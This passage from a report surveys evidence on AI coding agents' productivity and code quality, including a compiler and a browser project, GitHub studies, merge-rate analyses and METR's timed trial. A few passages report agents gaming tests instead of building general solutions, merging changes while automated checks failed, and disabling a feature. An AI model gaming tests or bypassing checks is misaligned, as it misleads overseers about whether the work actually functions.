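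Carlini acknowledges that the compiler was not nearly finished, despite the 99% figure. It relied on GCC, the established free compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a program ready to run, were still faulty, so the demonstration used GCC's. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations without fully succeeding.

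Outside reviewers found faults that the tests had missed. A C compiler should reject programs that break the rules of the language. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that this one accepted many such programs, including some that declare the same variable twice in the same scope. The project had not included the freely available tests for these rules. Lattner saw signs that the agents had worked toward passing tests and neglected general solutions, and doubted that the compiler would handle code outside its test suite well.

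Carlini had anticipated this problem. Most of the human effort went into the tests, because agents left alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, and they will solve the wrong one if the tests are slightly wrong. Carlini warns that with no one watching, "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

### A browser with a million lines of code

When Cursor announced its web browser project, it mainly emphasized the project's size. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked for nearly a week and written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", and the news drew more than 6 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

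Two days after the announcement, a blogger tried to build the browser from its million lines of published code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that none of the latest 100 commits would build cleanly, so an outsider could not run the browser at that point. The agents had also merged recent pull requests while the project's automatic checks were failing.

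Cursor soon fixed the build and added instructions. Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working browser (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign, and Willison's own site was readable. Willison was impressed, having predicted days earlier that a browser like this would take until 2029.

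Lin explained the broken builds in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026). At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once and making thousands of commits an hour. Making sure that every commit worked would have slowed them all down, so Lin let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. At that speed, 100 commits could cover just a few minutes of work, so a run of 100 broken ones is less serious than it sounds. But because of such runs, the project's nearly 30,000 commits can't be counted as 30,000 working improvements.

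The interview also qualifies the claim that the agents built the browser from scratch. They used existing software for part of the page layout, which Lin had not intended. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work yet, and an agent had switched it off. Lin meant the browser as a way to study how large groups of agents work together, not as a product for real use, and any value it had for Cursor lay mostly in what the company learned.

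A month later, Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) reported that the browser had over three million lines of code. The firm, which sells this kind of analysis, estimated that people would need about 110 years of work to write it. That estimate converts lines of code into labour at the usual rate, so a tidier browser with half as many lines would have come out at about 55 years. The firm rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees. It expects a change to the browser to take about four times as long as the same change to a well-built system.

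## From lines of code to software in use: a study of 100,000 developers

Cursor's browser had more than three million lines of code and no intended users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much of the extra code that people write with AI becomes finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Developers who adopted AI tools changed many times more lines of code than before, but their releases rose by only about 30%.

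### How the study worked

GitHub's public records show who made each commit and opened each pull request, and when each project published a release. Demirer and colleagues added confidential records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on who used its AI coding tool, Copilot. They sorted AI tools into three generations. Autocomplete, which Copilot introduced in June 2022, suggests the next piece of code while a developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code, which arrived in early 2025, edit files and run tests on request while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which followed in May 2025, take on a whole task alone and submit a pull request.

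The researchers took adoption dates for Copilot's autocomplete and its interactive agent from Microsoft's records. For the other tools, they looked for traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they used a developer's first commit to such a file as the adoption date.

The study is an event study, which compares people before and after they adopt a tool and also compares them with similar people who did not adopt it then. The second comparison matters because people often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy stretch. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier, choosing the candidate with the most similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks.

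The researchers went back a year for two reasons. By 2025, many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it in private, so a comparison with them would hide part of the effect. Those who did avoid it may have been less active in general.

The researchers divided each person's weekly output by that person's own earlier average:

*effect = adopter's percentage change − matched developer's percentage change*

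If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 10 (+150%) while the matched developer goes from 4 to 5 (+25%), the effect is 125%. The study averages these percentages, so a developer who makes one commit a week counts as much as one who makes a hundred. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

### The effect at each stage

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
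|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

The last column adds the three effects to the original output. For commits, 100% + 36% + 109% + 34% comes to 279%, or 2.8 times the original. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the study did not observe anyone whose code grew 17.3 times through all three effects combined. Autonomous agents cannot publish releases, and the researchers left that cell empty, but the agents' pull requests may still have contributed to the 20% in the column beside it.

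With interactive agents alone, a developer who used to change 100 lines of code would now change 841, but 100 pull requests would rise to 165 and 100 releases to 120.

The change in releases also varied widely between tools. Releases rose 29% among adopters of Claude Code but hardly at all among adopters of Codex (+0.2%) or Copilot's interactive agent (+1.3%). Codex's adopters still changed almost nine times as many lines as before. Developers chose their own tools, so the gap may reflect who picked Claude Code as much as how well it works.

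Better models increased the effect on commits. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain fell and then levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The analysis stops in early February 2026, and anyone with 21 weeks of use by then had adopted their tool by about early September 2025, so the results describe the agents of 2025.

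### What the line count contains

The 17.3 is the most striking figure in the study but the least informative. GitHub's line count includes every line a commit adds or deletes in any file, so reformatting a file or copying in someone else's library counts the same as writing new code. A few very large weeks can also dominate the average. Before adoption, agent users changed about 26,000 lines a week on average, while the median was between 1,000 and 1,600, depending on the tool.

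Percentages also look large when the starting point is small. Demirer and colleagues split the developers into tenths by their earlier output and estimated the effect of interactive agents on each tenth. They ranked developers separately for each row below, using the type of output in that row.

| | Least active tenth | Fifth tenth | Busiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +13,109% | +220% | −3% |
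| Commits | +1,285% | +91% | +12% |
| Pull requests | +262% | +86% | +9% |
| Releases | +59% | +35% | −1% |

The shrinking effect is absent among the busiest tenth of developers, where neither lines nor releases grew, although the researchers describe it as robust across levels of activity. Because busy developers write a large share of all code, total code must have grown by far less than the average percentage gain. If one person goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%.

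Agents are also known for writing more lines of code than a task needs. The researchers accept that this may inflate the counts of lines and files. The extra length can't explain why pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%, since neither count depends on how long the code is.

### The weak-link model

A release needs code, but it also needs people to review the code, test it and decide that it is ready. Demirer and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a weak link, which they take from the economics of growth. When the steps of a process depend on one another, speeding up one step helps only until another holds everything up. Their formula for a single stage is:

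*growth in output = [w × Aʳ + (1 − w)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ*

*A* is the factor by which the supply from the previous stage grows while human effort at this stage stays the same. The weight *w* is how much the stage relies on that supply, and the remaining weight is on human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is near zero, extra supply is of little use without more human effort, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without wheels.

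The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes *r* equal to −3. Suppose code and human effort have equal weight and AI produces ten times as much code. Since 10 to the power of −3 is 0.001, the bracket equals 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5, or 0.5005. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.26, so output grows by 26%. With unlimited code, the first term falls to zero and the result still rounds to 1.26.

Most of the gain comes early, since doubling the code already raises output by 21%. The result depends heavily on σ. At σ = 1, ten times the code would give 3.2 times the output, and if code could fully replace human effort, it would give 5.5 times the output.

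Equal weights make the arithmetic easy, but the weight that best fits the data is 0.75. Ten times the code would then raise output at the next stage by 59%. However, a line of code passes through five further stages on its way to a release, and some of the gain disappears at each. The researchers fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Starting from its 228% increase in lines and applying the formula five times gives a close match:

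| | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% in the model. Interactive agents raised them by 20%. The researchers attribute the excess over 9% to agents also helping at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

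The good fit is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers fitted two parameters to only five measurements. The model also holds human effort fixed at each later stage, but a developer who saves ten hours of coding can spend some of them on review, which would raise the limit. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the estimate of 0.25 as suggestive.

### Testing the method on tools without AI

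Nobody assigned these tools at random. A developer who installs Claude Code may be about to start a large project and would have written more code anyway. To see how much this matters, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopting Docker leaves a file in the project, much as adopting Claude Code does, so the researchers could date its adoption in the same way.

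Commits jumped after people adopted GitHub Pro or Docker, then fell back within weeks. In weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro adopters, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, 23% higher for Docker adopters, and 109% higher for adopters of interactive agents. In raw numbers, Docker adopters ended up making no more commits than their matched developers, while Claude Code adopters made about four more a week than theirs.

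The autocomplete result also roughly agrees with earlier field experiments that randomly assigned Copilot to developers and found a gain of about 26%, compared with 36% here. Two of the three economists also worked on those experiments. This check covers only the oldest of the three generations, but together with the Docker comparison it makes a strong case that AI tools raise the number of commits.

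The case is weaker for releases, which rose by 12% among Docker's adopters, compared with 10% for autocomplete and 20% for interactive agents. The 8-point difference between Docker and interactive agents has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

Docker's adopters also changed 183% more lines, so the effect shrank steeply from lines to releases even for a tool that writes no code. Docker may have made these people more productive, and some of them probably used AI as well, so the Docker comparison overstates the bias in the method. Still, at least part of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 seems to come from the counts themselves rather than from a human bottleneck.

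### What counts as a release

The study credits a developer with every release from any project they have committed to in the past twelve weeks, even if someone else published it. A developer who starts contributing to more projects will therefore be credited with more releases even if none of those projects publishes more often. Interactive agents raised the number of projects developers contributed to by 26%, enough to account for the whole 20% rise in releases.

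Other features of the measure push the estimate down. A project that publishes twice in one week counts only once. The researchers also left out everyone with no releases in the weeks before adoption, because they could not calculate a percentage change from zero. That removed about 88% of agent adopters, including anyone who published their first program thanks to an agent.

Releases also vary in size, and a corrected spelling mistake counts the same as a complete new product. The benefit to users could grow by much more than 30% if agents lead developers to put more into each release, or by less if developers use agents to publish more trivial updates. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, which is one reason they looked at what happened to software after it was released.

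### More apps, no more use

The researchers counted new programs in four stores: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (extensions for Google's browser), and SourceForge (an older site for desktop software).

| | New programs per month, earlier | New programs per month, latest |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 (mid-2026) |
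| Chrome | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (mid-2026) |

Google Play's recovery followed a long decline from more than 120,000 a month in 2020. Chrome's growth began in 2024, before agents were common. SourceForge had no increase, perhaps because its developers use AI less.

For the three larger stores, the researchers added up how much people used each month's new programs in their first three months. They used downloads for Google and Chrome, and the number of ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads. Between 2024 and 2025, total use stayed roughly level at Apple and Google and continued to fall at Chrome, so the new programs had not brought any measurable increase in use.

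The share of apps and extensions with almost no users grew during 2025. On Apple's App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. On Google Play, the share of apps with no more than 100 downloads rose by a smaller amount.

Demirer and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The extra apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish an app that its maker would once have abandoned, while testing and polishing still take human effort. Or the apps may be as good as ever but hard to find, because people have limited attention and a store can recommend only so many at once. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, since agents had been widely available for barely a year. Later figures could help, because good apps that were slow to find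 users should gain them in their second year, while poor ones should not.

The researchers also consider whether users benefited by switching to apps that suited them better, which would leave total use unchanged. They reject this because a larger share of new apps failed to find even a small audience. But the number of new apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. If 21 of every 100 new Apple apps used to reach ten ratings and 14 do now, more apps reach that level once launches grow by more than half. Apple's monthly launches had at least doubled by April 2026, so more new apps than before probably found some users, and a few people may well have found a better app.

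Downloads are a poor guide to the value of small programs. A club secretary who uses an agent to build a program for tracking 30 members benefits from it even if nobody else installs it.

### Evidence from inside companies

Much of the world's software never appears in an app store or a public project, because companies write it for their own use or keep the code private. According to Microsoft's data for November 2025, the GitHub study's method identified only 24% of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent, because the rest used it solely on private code.

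Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, fill part of this gap. The two Harvard economists used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover 300 million work events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all, so the comparison group worked in the same months. They argue that when a company adopted AI depended largely on how long security and legal approval took.

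After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which close when the code goes into live use, and completed features or projects. Both rose slightly, but neither rise was statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also checked whether issues had become larger, using a model that predicts how long an engineer would need to resolve each one, and found no change.

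The 30% increase in lines is far smaller than 741%, partly because Chen and Stratton measured whole companies, including engineers who rarely used the agents. Professional engineers also probably resemble the busiest developers on GitHub, whose output changed least. The smaller figure is another reason to distrust reports of very large increases in code.

Their study gives direct evidence of a bottleneck, which in the GitHub study was only inferred from the pattern of results. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French technology site Developpez that appears to describe the same research, reports that review time rose 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled.

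*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source projects before and after they began working with agents. Unlike in the GitHub study, coding effort stayed about the same. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened among 228 developers in projects with no sign of agents, so Awan attributes it to a wider change in how people develop software.

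The two designs have opposite weaknesses. Some of Awan's comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace, which would hide a real effect. Demirer and colleagues avoid that by using a comparison from a year earlier, but their estimate then includes the effect of anything else that changed for everyone in the months after adoption and had not changed a year earlier, such as a general move towards easier approval. Docker's adopters in 2025 faced the same conditions, and their smaller gain in commits suggests that such changes account for only a modest part of the agents' estimated effect.

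Microsoft's role is another possible source of bias, because it supplied confidential data and sells one of the tools under study. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which published *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* as a working paper, notes that at least one co-author disclosed potentially relevant relationships. The results do not favor Microsoft, however, since Copilot's interactive agent raised commits by 43%, compared with 199% for Claude Code.

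### Whether the bottleneck will last

The limits in the weak-link model apply only while the later stages need people. If an agent could review code without a human check, review would no longer hold back the other stages. The results already suggest a shift in this direction. Interactive agents raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete, and autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, had a larger effect on pull requests than on commits. An estimate from 2025 may therefore be too low for the agents of late 2026.

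Companies can also move people to where work piles up. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Demirer told Eastwood that firms could use smaller teams to write code and assign more people to merging, releasing and maintaining it. He also suggested using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals.

Faster review would increase the number of merges and releases even if it missed more faults, so it has value only if it still catches them.

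## Merged pull requests: what a merge shows and what follows it

GitHub records every merge, so researchers often judge coding agents by the share of their pull requests that projects merge. A US export control directive created an unusually clean test of what this share can detect when it cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from June 12, 2026. Anthropic had released the model three days before the cutoff. Its users had to fall back on weaker models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the same developers' merges with and without Fable 5.

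### The same developers with and without a model

Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model it used. From these lines, Hua identified 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban, and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 around the same time but had never used Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

Hua used difference-in-differences, as Demirer and colleagues did in their study of AI adopters. This method subtracts the comparison group's change from the change among the affected developers, and it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Their seven-day merge rates were similar before the release, at 92.7% and 91.5%.

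Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could well be zero. Developers with access used the model for 82% of their pull requests in the first three days, but only 27% after access returned. Adjusting for this partial use, Hua estimates an effect of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

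Hua also studied five ordinary model upgrades between April and September 2026, comparing 1,208 developers' pull requests in the week before each release with those in the week after. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%).

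### Authors who merge their own work

In Hua's sample of 2,019 pull requests, the pull request author's own account had merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. A merge in this sample therefore mostly shows that developers were satisfied with what their own agents had written. The maintainers in METR's study, who reviewed code without knowing who wrote it, applied a much stricter test.

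The merge rate also had almost no room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers who later switched had 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days. For 84% of these developers, the rate was already 100%, so no model could have improved it.

Hua checked several outcomes that had more room to change. About three quarters of pull requests were already being merged within an hour, and that share did not change. The share that failed an automated check changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). Developers reverted 0.3% of merged changes within 30 days, whether the pull request named Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. These results make it less likely that the high starting rate fully explains the lack of an effect.

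Even so, the paper's title goes further than its evidence, because merge counts can't show whether the stronger models did more valuable work. The upgrade results make a jump of much more than 10% in weekly merges unlikely, at least in the first week. But a better model could save its user an hour on a change, or write a version that needs less repair, and the developer would still merge one pull request. Hua found no sign that people gave the new models harder tasks, but judged difficulty by the length of descriptions and the number of files they mention, which are rough guides.

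Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. If so, the newer model's higher benchmark scores matter little for routine work but might matter a good deal for work people have not yet given to agents. The sample is also narrow, since only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description.

Merge rates can also make a weaker model look better than a stronger one. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared the two only within the same developer and project, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent difference came from which developers chose each model and which projects they worked on.

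### How much review agents' code gets

Self-merging is also common outside Hua's sample. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, to study projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) between December 2024 and July 2025. People or bots merged 57.7% of the accepted agent pull requests within six minutes. Merges within two minutes and without recorded review were about three times as common for agents' pull requests as for people's.

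A developer may have checked the code before opening the pull request, so a quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read it. Nor does it mean that agents approve their own work. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that agent or bot accounts approved only 0.24% of merged pull requests, and in most of those a person had finished reviewing before the bot merged the code.

The meaning of a merge depends heavily on the project. Russo found that differences between projects account for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open, even after adjusting for the agent and the size of the change. Projects also differed more in how they treated agents' pull requests than in how they treated people's. An agent can therefore get a high merge rate by working mainly in projects that merge changes with little scrutiny.

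Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand and found that only 35.7% of the rejected ones were clear failures by the agent. Others were rejected because of the project's workflow or for reasons nobody wrote down.

### Fixes, reverts and rework

Later repairs may be a better indicator of quality than the merge itself. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for pull requests that fixed, within 30 days, a fault introduced by an earlier one. People checked a sample of the matches and a language model judged the rest. Fixes followed 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's, a difference of little more than one fix per hundred merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents,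 with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a more favourable result for some agents. Within 90 days, 6.1% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex were counted as reverted, compared with 11.5% of those by humans and 14.5% of those by Devin. Agents' changes were also less likely than human ones to contain a pattern associated with security flaws, such as a password written into the code (2.9% compared with 4.6%). But Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if any later commit to its most-changed file had a message that looked like a revert, even if that commit undid somebody else's work. This looser definition probably explains much of the difference between 11.5% here and 0.3% in Hua's study.

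The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of agents. Codex did best on reverts in Kraishan's study, but it had the highest share of merges that needed a fix among the five agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied (5.5%, against 3.7% for Devin).

A third comparison also favours agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, matched 2,275 merged agent pull requests from Python projects with the same number by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. All three studies rely largely or entirely on agents' work from 2025.

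*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) has newer data from 182 projects, covering May 2025 to May 2026. Xia and Miller followed each added line until someone changed or deleted it. Overall, agents' lines lasted about as long as people's, but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a rate about 50% higher. After 180 days, bug fixes had touched 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Across projects, the bug-fix burden was roughly 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of merges that went unreviewed.

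This result depends on which later changes are classified as bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, compared classification methods on 854,139 lines from 215 projects. Language models agreed with human judges far better than simple keyword rules did, and they classified about one change in four as a fix for both agents' and people's code. Rahman and colleagues also approximated Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the result changed with the classification method. However, Xia and Miller's classifier agreed very closely with a person on 100 sample commits, so the higher rate of bug fixes remains plausible but unsettled.

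Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the survival analysis, varying choices such as how to track a line of code that moves. Of these, 44 covered agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot. The agents' code lasted longer than people's in 24 of them and a shorter time in only one. Of the 44 versions for Devin, which works alone, 40 showed no difference. Long survival is ambiguous evidence of quality, since code may go unchanged because it is good or because nobody uses the feature it supports.

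Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to its own merges, while Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of all later changes to agents' code. These findings can both be true because fixes are a small part of later changes. Even when an agent writes the fix, someone usually has to notice the fault and ask for the fix.

### Complexity and written instructions

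Code can work and still make the next change harder. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) tracked projects before and after their first agent pull request and compared them with similar projects that had not adopted agents. They measured cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, which rises with nested loops and conditions. They also counted warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it.

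After projects adopted agents, complexity rose by about 39% and warnings by about 18%, adjusted for the amount of code. The gain in speed was less consistent. Projects for which an agent was the first visible AI tool made 36% more commits, but projects that had already used AI-assisted editors made only 3% more, an increase that could be due to chance. Some quality measures had started to diverge before adoption, so agents may not have caused all of the increase in complexity and warnings.

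Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, split the same projects by whether they had saved written instructions for AI tools alongside their code. Such a file might tell an agent to follow the team's naming rules, or to run certain checks before it finishes. Among projects with no earlier AI tool, those with instructions had much smaller increases in complexity:

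| Change after adopting agents | No written instructions | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

The instructions take little effort to write, so writing them is sensible whatever the exact benefit. But fewer than 4% of the projects with instructions had saved them before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that teams that write such files may also review more carefully or use better models. Judging by the standard errors of the two estimates, the gap in complexity could also have arisen by chance.

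### Surveys and telemetry from companies

Most of this evidence comes from open-source projects. For companies, the best-known source is Google's DORA programme, which surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025 (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). DORA asks about throughput (how fast and how often a team gets changes into live use) and instability (how often those changes cause failures or need urgent repair).

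In 2024, teams that used more AI reported lower throughput. In 2025 they reported higher throughput, but AI use was still associated with more instability (RedMonk, 2025). Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved first, since teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. These survey findings are associations based on what people reported about their own teams.

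Faros, DX and CircleCI publish figures drawn from engineering systems, and each has a commercial interest in the subject. Faros and DX sell tools for measuring software teams, and CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two of highest use. In the high-use quarters, developers merged 16% more pull requests and completed 66% more epics, which are large features that take several weeks or more. Bugs per developer rose 54%, and the median review took about five times as long. Releases to live use became 11% less frequent among the tenth of teams that had data on them.

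These figures have no comparison group. Faros also left out every measure without a statistically significant link to AI use. Its most alarming figure, a 243% rise in incidents per pull request, is hard to reconcile with its reported increases of 58% in monthly incidents and 16% in merges per developer, which together would imply a rise of roughly 36%. Faros may have used different teams for each figure, or averaged percentages in a way that gives great weight to teams that started with almost no incidents.

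Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering practice helps. DORA concludes that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros reports that teams with strong practices deteriorated just as much as the others, and argues that surveys miss this because developers feel faster long before incidents accumulate. Faros's criticism of surveys is reasonable, but Xia and Miller worked from code and found less trouble in projects that reviewed more of their changes, which supports DORA.

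CircleCI's data suggest that averages hide large differences between teams. According to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, the average number of automated build and test runs rose 59% in a year, but almost all of the gain went to the top 5% of teams. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports that across more than 500 companies, the share of code written by AI rose from 24% in late 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026. Both figures measure activity, and DX warns that developers in these companies now have to review and maintain a great deal of code that AI wrote.

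### The load on open-source maintainers

A company that sends its own reviewers too many pull requests pays for the time they spend on them. In open source, a stranger can send an agent's pull request to a project whose maintainers are often volunteers, who then spend their own time reading it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

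Reviewing an agent's pull request often doesn't lead to a merge. In Kraishan's data, projects had merged only 43% of Copilot's 4,970 pull requests, and those with review records had received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. Discussion also seems less likely to lead to a merge when the pull request comes from an agent. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, each extra reviewer comment is associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for a human's pull request and 2.8% lower odds for an agent's. Reviewers may comment most on the agents' worst work, but either way the time they spend on these discussions yields fewer merged changes.

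The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. It had paid rewards for valid reports since 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in January 2026 that more than 15% of reports had once proved genuine, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as AI-generated submissions increased. Each false report took time to disprove, and Stenberg described the toll on the small team that handles them. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

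## Timed trials with developers: measured speed and believed speed

Merge counts don't show how long the work took. A timed trial does, because developers record their hours on each task. The tasks on which they may use AI are chosen at random. METR ran the best-known such trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported that AI made 16 experienced developers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. The models they used are now several generations old, so the slowdown is a historical result, but the mistaken belief still matters to anyone who judges agents by asking their users.

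### The trial of early 2025

The participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had typically worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, split into tasks of up to about two hours. They estimated how long each task would take them with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether to allow AI. With AI allowed, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

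The measure is hard to inflate because the tasks were listed in advance, and writing longer code or splitting pull requests doesn't shorten the time spent on a listed task. The recorded time also included changes that reviewers requested, so careless work counted against AI if a reviewer sent it back.

*change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1*

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The formula alone gives 34%, but the researchers adjusted for task difficulty because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. The interval only just excludes zero, and a method that also allows for chance in which developers took part gave a somewhat wider one.

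### What the developers believed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. By that estimate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it, but the measured average was 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers were otherwise reasonable judges of time. Their estimates for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. They did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

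The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that work with AI took less effort, which might make it seem faster, though others noticed no difference. Less effort is also a benefit in itself, which task times don't measure. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

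Fowler's practice of asking developers whether they feel more productive would have given the wrong answer here. Sixteen developers are too few to show how large this error usually is, but they had used the tools for weeks and knew the work extremely well, so unfamiliarity with either doesn't easily explain it.

### Why AI slowed them down

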